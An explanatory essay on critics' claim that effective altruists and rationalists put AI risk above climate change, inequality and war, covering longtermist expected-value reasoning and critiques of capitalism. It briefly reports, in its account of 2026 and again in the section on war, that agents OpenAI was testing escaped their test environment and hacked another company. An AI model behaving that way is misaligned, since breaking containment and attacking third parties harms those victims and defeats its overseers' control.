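# The charge that effective altruists and rationalists put AI risk above climate, inequality and war

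## Effective altruism, rationalism and what their critics say

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. It began among philosophers and students in Oxford around 2009 as a way of comparing charities that help the very poor. Its adherents now also work on farm animal suffering, pandemics, nuclear war and the risk of people losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics, most of them on the political left, complain that AI has crowded out the other causes. They say that effective altruists and the rationalists, a related community, put a speculative catastrophe above climate change, inequality and war, partly because of where the movement's money comes from.

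### Who is who

Rationalists gathered online around LessWrong, a discussion forum, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They share an interest in reasoning well, for instance in noticing their own biases and putting numbers on their uncertainty. Nobody has to donate to belong. A writer in The New Republic observed in October 2026 that a common way into both communities is Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling of more than 600,000 words whose hero works out magic by rational inquiry. The Economist wrote in a leader the same month that the two groups had "blended". The Hindustan Times reprinted the leader as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*.

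Effective altruism and rationalism have only partly blended. Yudkowsky cares above all about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2013 he wrote on LessWrong that the other parts of effective altruism mattered to him only as a way of drawing people towards "the actual plot". The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes the remark in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile collection of such statements. By contrast, Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired the Oxford founders, told the Associated Press late in 2026 that his own giving goes to global poverty and animal suffering and that he also worries about climate change. He does not think AI safety makes up most of the movement. La Nación ran the interview as *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings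 his giving movement*.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so some effective altruists concluded that preventing it should come before any short-term concern. Others never accepted this argument, and fear of AI does not depend on it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anyone who finds that warning credible has reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive, without counting future generations.

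AI safety advocates, the people who work or campaign to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, need not be effective altruists or rationalists either. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who called for slower development in September 2026, and describes concern about AI safety as bipartisan.

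Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to classify. In 2010, as a graduate student, he signed the movement's pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income, and he is still number 43 on the list of signatories, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary that draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. At least fifty current and former employees, executives and investors of the company have signed too. Yet Amodei insists that he is not a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism". Émile Torres, one of the movement's fiercest critics, rejects such denials and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Critics who count the company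 as part of the movement can hold the movement answerable for what the company builds and sells, while those who don't have to look mainly at grants, charities and campaigns.

### From malaria nets to AI

Singer argued in a 1972 essay, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", that people in rich countries should do far more for the distant poor. In 2009, 23 people signed a pledge to give at least 10% of their income, and Giving What We Can formed around it. Singer recalled in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column answering the attacks of 2026, that the Oxford group found some charities do hundreds of times more good than others and published the research for anyone to use. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa, became the standard example of a highly effective charity.

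In February 2012 Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which included Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser. Some followers took highly paid jobs in finance or technology to donate more, a practice called "earning to give". In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority area, and 80,000 Hours declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem.

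Weiss-Blatt denies that this was a change of course. She argues that AI was the core aim from the beginning and poverty was the bait. She cites a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a public discourse about the global poor from an internal one about AI. She also has some revealing quotations. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a forum that the careers project which became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about "lives saved". A leading figure in Giving What We Can replied that this was right for its public face, and that committed members could hear about existential risk. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs poverty for anyone who takes the arguments seriously. In 2015 Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger who supports AI safety work, recommended being "kind of quiet" about it in public.

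These remarks show that several influential people ranked AI first well before 2016 and that some of them preferred not to advertise it. They do not show that the founders planned to deceive anyone. MacAskill added in the same message that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do. The movement's 2017 survey found that newcomers tend to start with poverty and warm to AI later, which is consistent with a recruitment funnel but also with people finding the argument persuasive. Even so, some insiders were uncomfortable too. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and was happy to find existential risk at the top, later wrote that the gap between the public material and the core's views somewhat resembled a conspiracy or a church. The events of 2016 look like large institutions openly adopting a ranking that part of the leadership already held, rather than a sudden conversion.

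The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX interrupted the movement's growth. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the movement's largest donors and its most famous case of earning to give. FTX failed in November 2022. A year later a jury convicted him on seven fraud charges, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. To critics, the affair proved that people who think only of consequences will excuse any means. A writer in The New Republic cites Bankman-Fried's messages to a journalist after the crash as an admission that his altruism had been a cover for pursuing wealth and power. The affair is relevant to the character of the movement's patrons and to its judgement in embracing them, but not to whether AI is dangerous.

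After several hard years, the movement revived. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Events in AI had put the movement back in the news. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had got out of their test environment and hacked another company. Coxon resigned in September, and three days later Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. There was also new money from Anthropic, which opened its initial public offering in the autumn at around 1.5 trillion dollars, according to Jacob Davis in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Many of the people Anthropic has made rich have promised to give away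 part of their fortunes.

### The attack from the right

The loudest critics of autumn 2026 were Donald Trump and his allies, who charged that the movement would stifle AI. About a year earlier, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had already blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar plot by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). The administration pressed the theme harder after Amodei's essay. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recounted that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy.

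A memo then circulated in the White House. Its author accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, report that he is a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House, though press reports have since called it a White House memo.

Along with the abuse, the right makes an argument against slowing AI. The administration holds that a slowdown would let China win the race for AI. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, in the right-wing newsletter Dossier, adds that the rules Amodei wants would overwhelm smaller competitors with compliance costs, leave the leading companies as a cartel and end in a "U.N. for AI". The Economist notes that leading effective altruists do want to slow the technology, so the right has described their aim correctly,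 and the dispute is over whether the aim is a good one. Much of the campaign doesn't address that question. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), the New York Post ran a story about the romantic life of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that barely discussed his work. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other critics think the whole attack distracts from growing public concern about AI.

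The left's complaint partly contradicts the right's. Left-wing critics hold that the movement neglects climate change, but Trump claims that the people who warn about AI are the same ones who warned about the climate, and the Post listed climate change among the causes to which effective altruists funnel their wealth. The New Republic's writer sees in the movement a moral excuse for riches. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Both camps speak of a cult and an arrogant elite, and both bring up Bankman-Fried. Either side can use Weiss-Blatt's work, since she objects to strict licensing of AI developers and also supplies the best evidence that the concern for the poor was a front.

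### Four claims in the complaint from the left

Critics on the left tend to present four claims as a single complaint, though each could be true while the others are false.

One can check the claim that AI is the movement's only concern against budgets and jobs, but few careful critics go that far. Davis writes in Jacobin that AI safety has come to "dominate", and he bases this largely on one year's grants by the biggest funder. Robinson acknowledges that AI now gets the most emphasis, but told AFP that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety and that global health has for years received much more money. Singer calls the idea that effective altruism is all about AI "a complete mischaracterization", which answers the stronger claim but not Davis's.

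The number of causes a movement supports does not show whether it ranks climate, inequality and war correctly. Some critics object to cause prioritisation itself, the practice of comparing problems to decide which deserve additional money and work. The New Republic's writer imagines a charity that spends 10,000 dollars a week helping former prisoners into jobs. The same sum spent on bed nets might save as many as eight children a week (about three, at the highest net price in the article), so a strict effective altruist could think the job scheme actively harmful. The Economist's editors, who admire much in the movement, argue instead that extinction is so terrible that, in a crude moral arithmetic, even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today.

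The charge of selective opposition concerns AI alone. It means opposing some of AI's harms and not others without a stated principle that explains the difference, so a person who ranks extinction first and gives reasons is not guilty of it merely for having a ranking. Critics point to the harms that AI already causes or enables: surveillance, discrimination, job loss, pollution and use in war. The conduct of people with ties to the movement is mixed evidence for the charge. Anthropic has refused to let its models serve some military purposes, and the administration has feuded with it as a result. But effective altruists also helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Economist's editors think this probably sped AI up by creating more laboratories and so more competition. Davis makes a similar complaint about technical safety research, arguing that much of it has made AI systems perform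 better without making them safe.

The remaining claim is that effective altruists overlook capitalism because of their money and outlook. Critics observe that the movement seldom asks for systemic change (change to laws, institutions or the economic order, as opposed to aid delivered within them), and they explain this by saying that its donors and recruits do well out of the present order. A list of billionaire patrons such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, proves neither point. Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic who spoke to the Associated Press for its article on Singer, criticises the doctrine itself. She argues that earning to give allows any profitable business so long as the right people hand out the proceeds, even though the business may be causing the problems that charities then try to repair. Singer told the same reporter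 that capitalism needs reform if it is to have a moral justification. The reform his current project seeks is for companies to give away at least 10% of their net profits, but a critic like Schiller could fairly object that this still relies on business profits to fund charity.

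## The critics' case on climate, inequality and war

Critics who think the movement ranks climate change, inequality and war too low usually criticize longtermism rather than the movement's work on poverty. Their complaint starts from a multiplication that Émile Torres set out in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres knew the argument first-hand, having spent some months as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded.

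### Why a lesser disaster counts for so little

Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty today and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent of the people who might live in the far future. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, calculated that 10²³ people could exist if humanity settled the galaxies around our own. That percentage of 10²³ is ten billion people, ten times the number who would be lifted out of poverty. A longtermist who wants to do the most good should therefore choose to benefit the future people, provided that each person gains about as much in either case.

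Torres writes of benefiting a share of the future population, while longtermists more often argue about a chance of saving all of it. Both have the same expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An action with a 10⁻¹³ chance of securing 10²³ lives is worth ten billion lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Benefiting the same fraction of 10²³ people would actually benefit ten billion of them.

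The calculation also works with a far smaller future population. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider a future of 10¹⁴ lives, roughly the number expected if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres asks readers to picture the two philosophers choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that makes it very slightly more likely that 10¹⁴ unborn people will come to exist. By their own reasoning, the two choices are equally good, so they would have to toss a coin.

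Any harm short of extinction counts for less in this comparison because humanity can recover from it. Suppose a disaster kills a billion people and the survivors rebuild completely. If 10¹⁴ people are still to live, the dead equal a hundred-thousandth of that number, so the disaster counts the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction. With 10²³ people to come, the equivalent chance falls to one in 100 trillion. Bostrom drew this conclusion when he described the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples" on the great sea of life. Tallinn applied the same standard to climate change in 2020, when he said it would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Torres concludes that billions could die in a climate catastrophe without greatly troubling a consistent longtermist, as long as enough of civilisation survived.

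Torres's choice of quotations makes longtermists sound more callous than they are. Bostrom did call a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers "a small misstep for mankind", but in his next sentence he suggests that we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Torres also quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers", a line from an earlier version of their paper. In the June 2021 version, they deny that the good we can do in the near future is small in any absolute sense. But they still rank the far future first, because they think we can do many times more good for it.

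The same reasoning can widen inequality as well as neglect it. In his 2013 dissertation, Nick Beckstead, an early member of Giving What We Can, suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so a life saved there would do more for later generations. He added "other things being equal", an important qualification because saving a life in a poor country costs so little. He has since added a note saying that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. His critics object that he hasn't withdrawn the reasoning. If people matter partly for what they will contribute to the distant future, those who already have schools, capital and laboratories have a stronger claim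 to help.

### Justice movements and war

Torres disputes what longtermists put into the sum, but the philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), denies that anyone could do such a sum properly. Effective altruists assume, she writes, that they can judge how well lives are going from a detached standpoint, which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, and can compare poor people abroad, farm animals and people not yet born on a single scale. Crary thinks that injustice can't be seen from this standpoint. Anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest against violence and barriers that particular institutions keep reproducing, and against the absence of reparations. Understanding what is wrong requires knowing the history of those institutions and the purpose they serve. Someone who looks only at gains and losses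 in wellbeing will miss this and may even strengthen the institutions, since they survive partly by hiding the suffering they cause.

Crary reports that effective altruists have an answer: they may have favoured small, measurable projects in practice, but nothing prevents them from evaluating social movements too, using qualitative methods from sociology or political theory if necessary. She replies that they can't say what does the "most good" without the detached standpoint, so giving it up would mean giving up their rankings. For the same reason, she rejects the compromise Peter Singer proposed in 2021. Singer doubts that we live at a uniquely decisive moment, and argues that getting people out of poverty and into school is as likely as almost anything else to improve the course of history, and will have done good even if it doesn't. Crary thinks effective altruists would still be blind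 to unjust structures even if they dropped their obsession with extinction.

She pressed the point about evidence in her opening remarks for a public debate, *Debate about Effective Altruism* (2024). She said effective altruists mostly neglect justice movements or dismiss them as ineffective, but "lack the resources for this negative assessment". They rely on the measures of welfare economics and on randomised controlled trials, which assign people at random to receive a programme or go without and so cannot be used to study a civil rights movement.

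Greaves and MacAskill's paper partly supports her. They use bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as their benchmark for the most good that money can do in the near future, because it is hard to find anything better with rigorous evidence behind it. They grant that something more speculative might do better, but they don't try to estimate how much good a campaign for land rights or against coal would do for the money. On AI safety, they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence and rely on expert judgement. The same kind of guesswork could be applied to social movements.

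This also weakens Crary's larger claim. Researchers can roughly estimate what a movement did for wages or life expectancy, even if the estimate leaves out what she cares about most. Her argument is more convincing as a rebuke to confident dismissals of justice movements than as proof that no effective altruist could ever assess one. She also wants these movements in the comparison because environmental and anti-racist campaigners have been fighting for a livable future since long before longtermism had a name. In her view, their work belongs among the ways of helping the far future, but Greaves and MacAskill consider only projects such as tracking asteroids, preventing pandemics and making AI safe.

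Effective altruists compare problems by scale (how big a problem is), neglectedness (how little is already spent on it) and tractability (how far extra effort would reduce it). In Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the science journalist John Horgan applies the tests of neglectedness and tractability to militarism, the belief that war is a permanent part of human life and that nations must therefore always keep armies.

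He calls militarism an "apex problem" because it makes other problems worse. War kills people and drives others from their homes. Preparing for it costs over $2 trillion a year that could go towards poverty, pandemics or the climate. Military money also draws scientists into weapons work, and American advances in weaponry start arms races with other nations. The American armed forces are a major funder of AI research, so people who worry about AI have reason to worry about militarism too.

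To show that war is neglected, Horgan can cite MacAskill, who observes that people trying to improve the world have mostly stopped discussing its risks. Activists whom Horgan has polled tend to regard peace between nations as unattainable. He argues that the problem is tractable because almost everyone except arms dealers and warmongers would welcome an end to war, and a few people at the top can stop one. For example, Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky could simply agree to end theirs.

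Horgan's argument about tractability is the weak part of his case. The fact that two presidents could make peace if they wanted to doesn't show how a donor could make them want to, and Horgan leaves open how hostile nations could disarm without tempting someone to attack. He also concedes that MacAskill takes war between great powers seriously, so they disagree about smaller wars and the habit of arming for them. He dismissed the danger from AI too quickly, writing that there were no signs of machines becoming self-motivated any time soon. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes that claim harder to defend, although his case about war doesn't depend on it.

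Some people who study existential risk agree with Horgan about what causes the great dangers. Haydn Belfield defends longtermism in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021) but observes that existential risks so far have come largely from state militaries and large companies. Luke Kemp, a critic of longtermism, calls such bodies "agents of doom", as Rupert Read recounts in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*. One can therefore accept everything longtermists believe about future generations and still conclude that longtermists should spend more of their effort on restraining armies.

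### Disputed numbers

In November 2022, the week after FTX collapsed, Kate Aronoff mocked an estimate of the existential risk from climate change by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Her whole comment on the calculation, in The New Republic, was "Numbers!" 80,000 Hours, which at the time ranked climate change seventh among the world's most pressing problems, had reasoned that if climate change had something like a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by itself, its contribution to other existential risks, such as nuclear war, would be at most a few orders of magnitude higher, "so something like 1 in 10,000".

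The joke contains an argument. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two of them turn one in a million into one in 10,000. Three would give one in 1,000, which is Toby Ord's estimate for climate change in *The Precipice* (2020), and four would give one in 100. The sentence that Aronoff quotes gives no reason to stop at two. Its starting figure is also only a supposition, so the result is one guess multiplied by another, although it looks like a measurement.

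The writers did call their number a guess, and readers can argue with a rough number more easily than with the word "unlikely". The ranking may also hold even if the estimates are well off, since Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. But the gap between two estimates is only as reliable as the weaker estimate, and the one for AI also rests on judgement.

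Aronoff's other examples concern the extinction standard. The same adviser said people could very probably survive even 13 degrees of warming with better buildings, air conditioning and moves to cooler places, though it granted that this would be an unprecedented humanitarian disaster. She also finds it odd that people who think in billions of years worry less about extreme warming because it would take decades or centuries. A slow disaster leaves time to respond, but this reasoning assumes that governments will use the time. She does not dismiss the whole movement, and credits its funders with supporting journalism and some groups that tackle the root causes of social problems.

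Better estimates would not satisfy Torres or Crary. Torres agrees that people matter equally whenever they are born, but denies that bringing a happy person into existence is equivalent to saving someone already alive. Crary thinks it makes no sense to ask in the abstract whether adding happy people makes the world better. Greaves and MacAskill anticipate an objection like Torres's and concede that if extinction is bad only for those who die in it, preventing it may no longer beat the best near-term projects. They reply that a hostile AI, or a dictator equipped with AI, might rule over a vast population instead of ending it. Future people would then exist either way, and AI safety would affect how well they live. So the case for AI safety can survive this objection even if the case for tracking asteroids does not.

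Other critics accept the method of calculation but dispute the inputs. *Effective Altruism Risks Perpetuating a Harmful Worldview*, a 2022 essay by a member of the movement, describes what its author calls a polycrisis, a set of crises that aggravate one another. Failed harvests, for example, push people to migrate and strain governments, and the war in Ukraine combined with the pandemic to disrupt supply chains and raise prices. The author argues that someone may be confident that none of these crises alone could end civilisation and still have little idea what they would do together. At the least, governments in trouble might race to build AI, experiment with dangerous pathogens or resort to risky geoengineering. Crary makes a similar point in passing. Ord holds that environmental damage is more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly, and Crary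 sees no reason why that should make it less urgent.

The essay uses the same reasoning as longtermists, that a small probability of total ruin is enough to justify attention. But it also argues that interactions of this kind are hard to model probabilistically. Climate change and war may therefore deserve a higher priority, but the essay does not establish how much higher.

Greaves and MacAskill's own estimates depend heavily on the inputs. They calculate how many lives $100 would save or add on average, first using their main estimate of the number of future people and then using two lower ones. Their bed net figure counts only lives saved in the near future.

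| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the largest estimate of future lives, asteroid detection, pandemic prevention and AI safety all beat bed nets by an enormous margin. On the smallest, only AI safety still beats them, while pandemic prevention falls just short and asteroid detection does much worse. Even AI safety falls behind on the smallest estimate if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001% and a billion dollars would remove only 0.001% of that chance. It would then save an expected 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill call such a combination of figures unreasonable, though they admit that this is contentious.

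### Are the probabilities really tiny?

Torres's examples are disturbing largely because the chances in them are so small. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires people to give up a large, certain benefit for a minute chance of a gigantic one. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for sure with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one and leave the thousand to die. They regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, although theories that avoid it also have strange results. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* defends such gambles, and the movement's forum carries a *Summary* of it.

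Longtermists need not follow Wilkinson, because they can deny that the chances are tiny. Belfield thinks that many of Torres's criticisms are true of Bostrom but not of later writers such as Ord. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, which is far higher than one in a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI between 1% and 10%, with a median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They use 0.1% as a cautious minimum, and estimate that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Together these figures give the spending a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. That is ten times the risk of death from cycling 35 miles, and people don't generally consider it fanatical to wear a helmet on such a ride.

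The reply works better for governments and large foundations than for ordinary donors, because a high chance that AI will go wrong does not mean that any particular donation is likely to prevent it. If the effect is proportional to the amount given, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by about one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small.

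With a high estimate of the risk, however, the case for AI doesn't depend on counting trillions of unborn people. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, a billion dollars spent on reducing AI risk would save 80,000 lives on average at the cautious estimate of 0.1%, and eight million at Ord's estimate of one in ten. The same money spent on bed nets would save 250,000. Someone who shares Ord's estimate can therefore put AI ahead of malaria without any of the reasoning that Torres attacks, but someone who accepts only the lower figure has to include future generations to reach the same ranking. Both AI figures assume that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of catastrophes, for which Greaves and MacAskill have no hard evidence.

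## The critics' case on capitalism

Effective altruists rank problems such as poverty, war and climate change separately, but many socialists think these problems have a common cause in capitalism, so that ranking them only compares symptoms. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) opens by bluntly claiming that socialism is the most effective altruism and that nobody needs another kind. These critics also argue that people who compare small additions within existing institutions can't see the common cause, and that effective altruists avoid the subject of capitalism because of their donors and friends.

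### Capitalism as the common cause

In *Capitalism, power and epistemology*, an essay he posted on the movement's forum in 2022, a recent Oxford geography graduate argues that capitalism causes extreme poverty, factory farming, climate change and much of modern war. Under capitalism, he writes, private companies own the means of production and run them for profit. When a resource runs out or customers have bought all they want, companies move on to another place or market. They leave behind damaged land and people who can no longer support themselves without the market. He argues that effective altruists spend nearly all their effort on the consequences of this process.

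His most striking figure comes from the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel and his colleagues, who estimated that rich countries drained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015 through unequal prices in trade, about thirty times what the poorer countries received in aid. But Hickel's team valued the poorer countries' resources and labour at rich-country prices, so the figure measures how much more those countries would have earned at those prices, not how much richer they would be without capitalism.

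In Scientific American, John Horgan also blames capitalism for climate change and inequality, but he grants that it has increased humanity's total wealth. Poverty and malaria are much older than capitalism, and one reader of the forum essay observed that people starved long before there were capitalists. Capitalism is a more convincing explanation for carbon emissions, which companies profit from without paying for the damage, than for the diseases that bed nets prevent.

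The essay's author also thinks that effective altruism helps capitalism survive by cleaning up its damage cheaply and letting billionaires appear benevolent, much as British food banks feed people without addressing why they are hungry. When a reader asked for a case in which an aid programme backed by the movement had prevented political change, he cited a study of rich donors in Teton County, Wyoming, who favoured politically safe local projects, but he acknowledged that their philanthropy was very different from effective altruism. Without a better example, his claim remains a hypothesis. He does not want anyone to stop giving, and he credits such aid with saving lives and still consults the movement's advice on where to donate.

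### Can the method see it?

The best-known argument about method is in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review of William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. MacAskill tells readers to think at the margin, asking what one more person or pound would add to what others are already doing, and to consider what would happen if they did nothing. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a forty-year career, but if she didn't take the job, someone else probably would and save most of the same people. A financier who gave $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation could save around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved.

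Srinivasan objects that this calculation holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. She writes that "the world is a given", and the individual makes careful small changes to it. Debt, imperialism and the exploitation of labour, which she counts among the deep sources of global misery, are then treated as fixed too, because a person deciding alone can't do much about them, even if many people acting together might.

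Expected-value calculations can handle some kinds of politics. MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to seek election to Parliament. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs, and he estimated the resources an MP controls. He put the expected value of her candidacy at £8 million, enough to justify it over her other options. Srinivasan asks how anyone could do the same for a would-be revolutionary. That would require estimating the probability of bringing about an unrecognisably different society and the value of living in it. MacAskill could score the conventional career because there was a record of similar careers, which is missing for the radical one.

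Her conclusion is more moderate than some of those who cite her suggest. She finds "no principled reason" for effective altruists to accept a benevolent capitalist's view of the world, since their commitment to doing the most good might lead them to favour revolution. They could even earn to give for it, as Friedrich Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx. Halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In the opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, a member of the movement praised her as unusually thoughtful for an outside critic, but added that her different view of the world could make the review frustrating to read.

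Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had already answered the general charge that summer, in a post arguing that effective altruists love systemic change. He said they supported it where they thought it would do the most good, and pointed to work on immigration and criminal justice. The philosopher Brian Berkey made the point more rigorously in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018), arguing that the critics either agree with effective altruism or hold an implausible position. If changing institutions would do more good than direct aid, effective altruists' own principles commit them to supporting it. If it would do less good, critics who still insist on it are asking people to help the badly off less than they could, which Berkey thinks few would accept on reflection.

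Berkey's argument succeeds against the charge that effective altruists are committed to capitalism in principle, but it does not settle whether they would recognise an effective campaign against capitalism. The forum essay argues that they wouldn't, and gives the example of a billionaire who wants to save a patch of rainforest. An adviser would struggle to put a value on a thousand hectares, because the forest supports species elsewhere and the people who live there regard it as part of their heritage. So the adviser might steer the money towards treating vitamin deficiencies, where the effects are easier to count. The residents might have asked for secure legal title to their land. The essay also warns that putting a price on the forest would be a first step towards selling it.

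The author's example supports a fair point about what gets counted, but he goes too far in concluding that the movement could never find the better option. He calls land rights an effective solution and cites supporting research, which the adviser could read too. Estimating a forest's value is also not the same as putting it up for sale. One reader of the essay said he donates to the Sunrise Movement, an American climate campaign, on the advice of Giving Green, which recommends climate charities. So people in the movement can assess campaigns, although those with easily counted results may still have an advantage.

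Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger, gave a different reason for caution in *Beware Systemic Change*, his 2015 reply to Srinivasan. Unlike people who buy bed nets to fight malaria, people who fund political causes usually face opponents who are just as sure that they are right and will spend money to undo the work. Political donors can also do great harm by backing the wrong side. Srinivasan's example of Engels shows the danger, since governments that claimed to follow Marx killed millions of people.

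This is a serious objection to revolution, but a weak reason for today's movement to avoid economic questions. Effective altruists now press for rules on AI and have made enemies in the White House as a result. They have therefore accepted the risks of political conflict in at least one area, and need another reason for not challenging capitalism.

### Why the subject seldom comes up

Horgan noticed that the index of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* has no entry for "capitalism" on its own. He finds this odd because the book dwells on how harmful ideologies can become "locked in", and Horgan thinks this has already happened with capitalism, which even communist China has adopted. He asks whether MacAskill is reluctant to criticise capitalism because he socialises with, and raises money from, free-market libertarians in the technology industry.

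Horgan puts this as a question and offers no evidence beyond the omission. Srinivasan had suggested two other explanations for the same omission in MacAskill's earlier book, neither of which requires pressure from donors. MacAskill's likely followers were privileged, ambitious young people who might not want to hear about the injustices of the system that formed them. He may also have thought that a cheerful book would raise more money for the poor.

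Effective altruists have their own explanations for the movement's silence on capitalism. In a forum discussion of anticapitalism, one suggested that if leading organisations attacked capitalism, they would attract ridicule and divide the movement, and that most members had no clear idea of what should replace capitalism. Others pointed to the misery that socialist governments had caused. The worry about ridicule partly supports Horgan, because it means some members would keep quiet for strategic reasons. The other explanations are ordinary disagreements with socialism, which people can hold regardless of who funds them. To show that money explains the silence, a critic would need evidence about grants and about members' politics before they joined.

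### A longtermist case against capitalism

The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh argues against capitalism from longtermist premises in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term* (2024). He defines capitalism as an economy in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most decisions about production while competing in markets. A command economy isn't capitalist, because people with political power decide what to produce, and neither is a market economy made up of worker cooperatives. Economies can be more or less capitalist in this sense.

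Venkatesh draws two conclusions. The weaker is that concern for long-term welfare gives us reason to make the economy less capitalist. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. We should judge economic systems at least partly by their effects on welfare, and future people's welfare matters as much as ours.
2. Most of the people whom an economic system affects have not been born yet.
3. Private owners respond to market prices, which leave out the interests of people in the far future.
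4. Private owners also give distant benefits less weight than a society that cared equally about every generation would.
5. Economic growth does not reliably make up for these failures.
6. To correct them, governments or other non-capitalist bodies must influence production or take some of it over.

The stronger conclusion is that we also have reason to replace capitalism as the main way of organising production. It needs two more premises:

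7. As long as capitalism predominates, owners will have the motive and the power to resist these corrections.
8. Some other system could do better.

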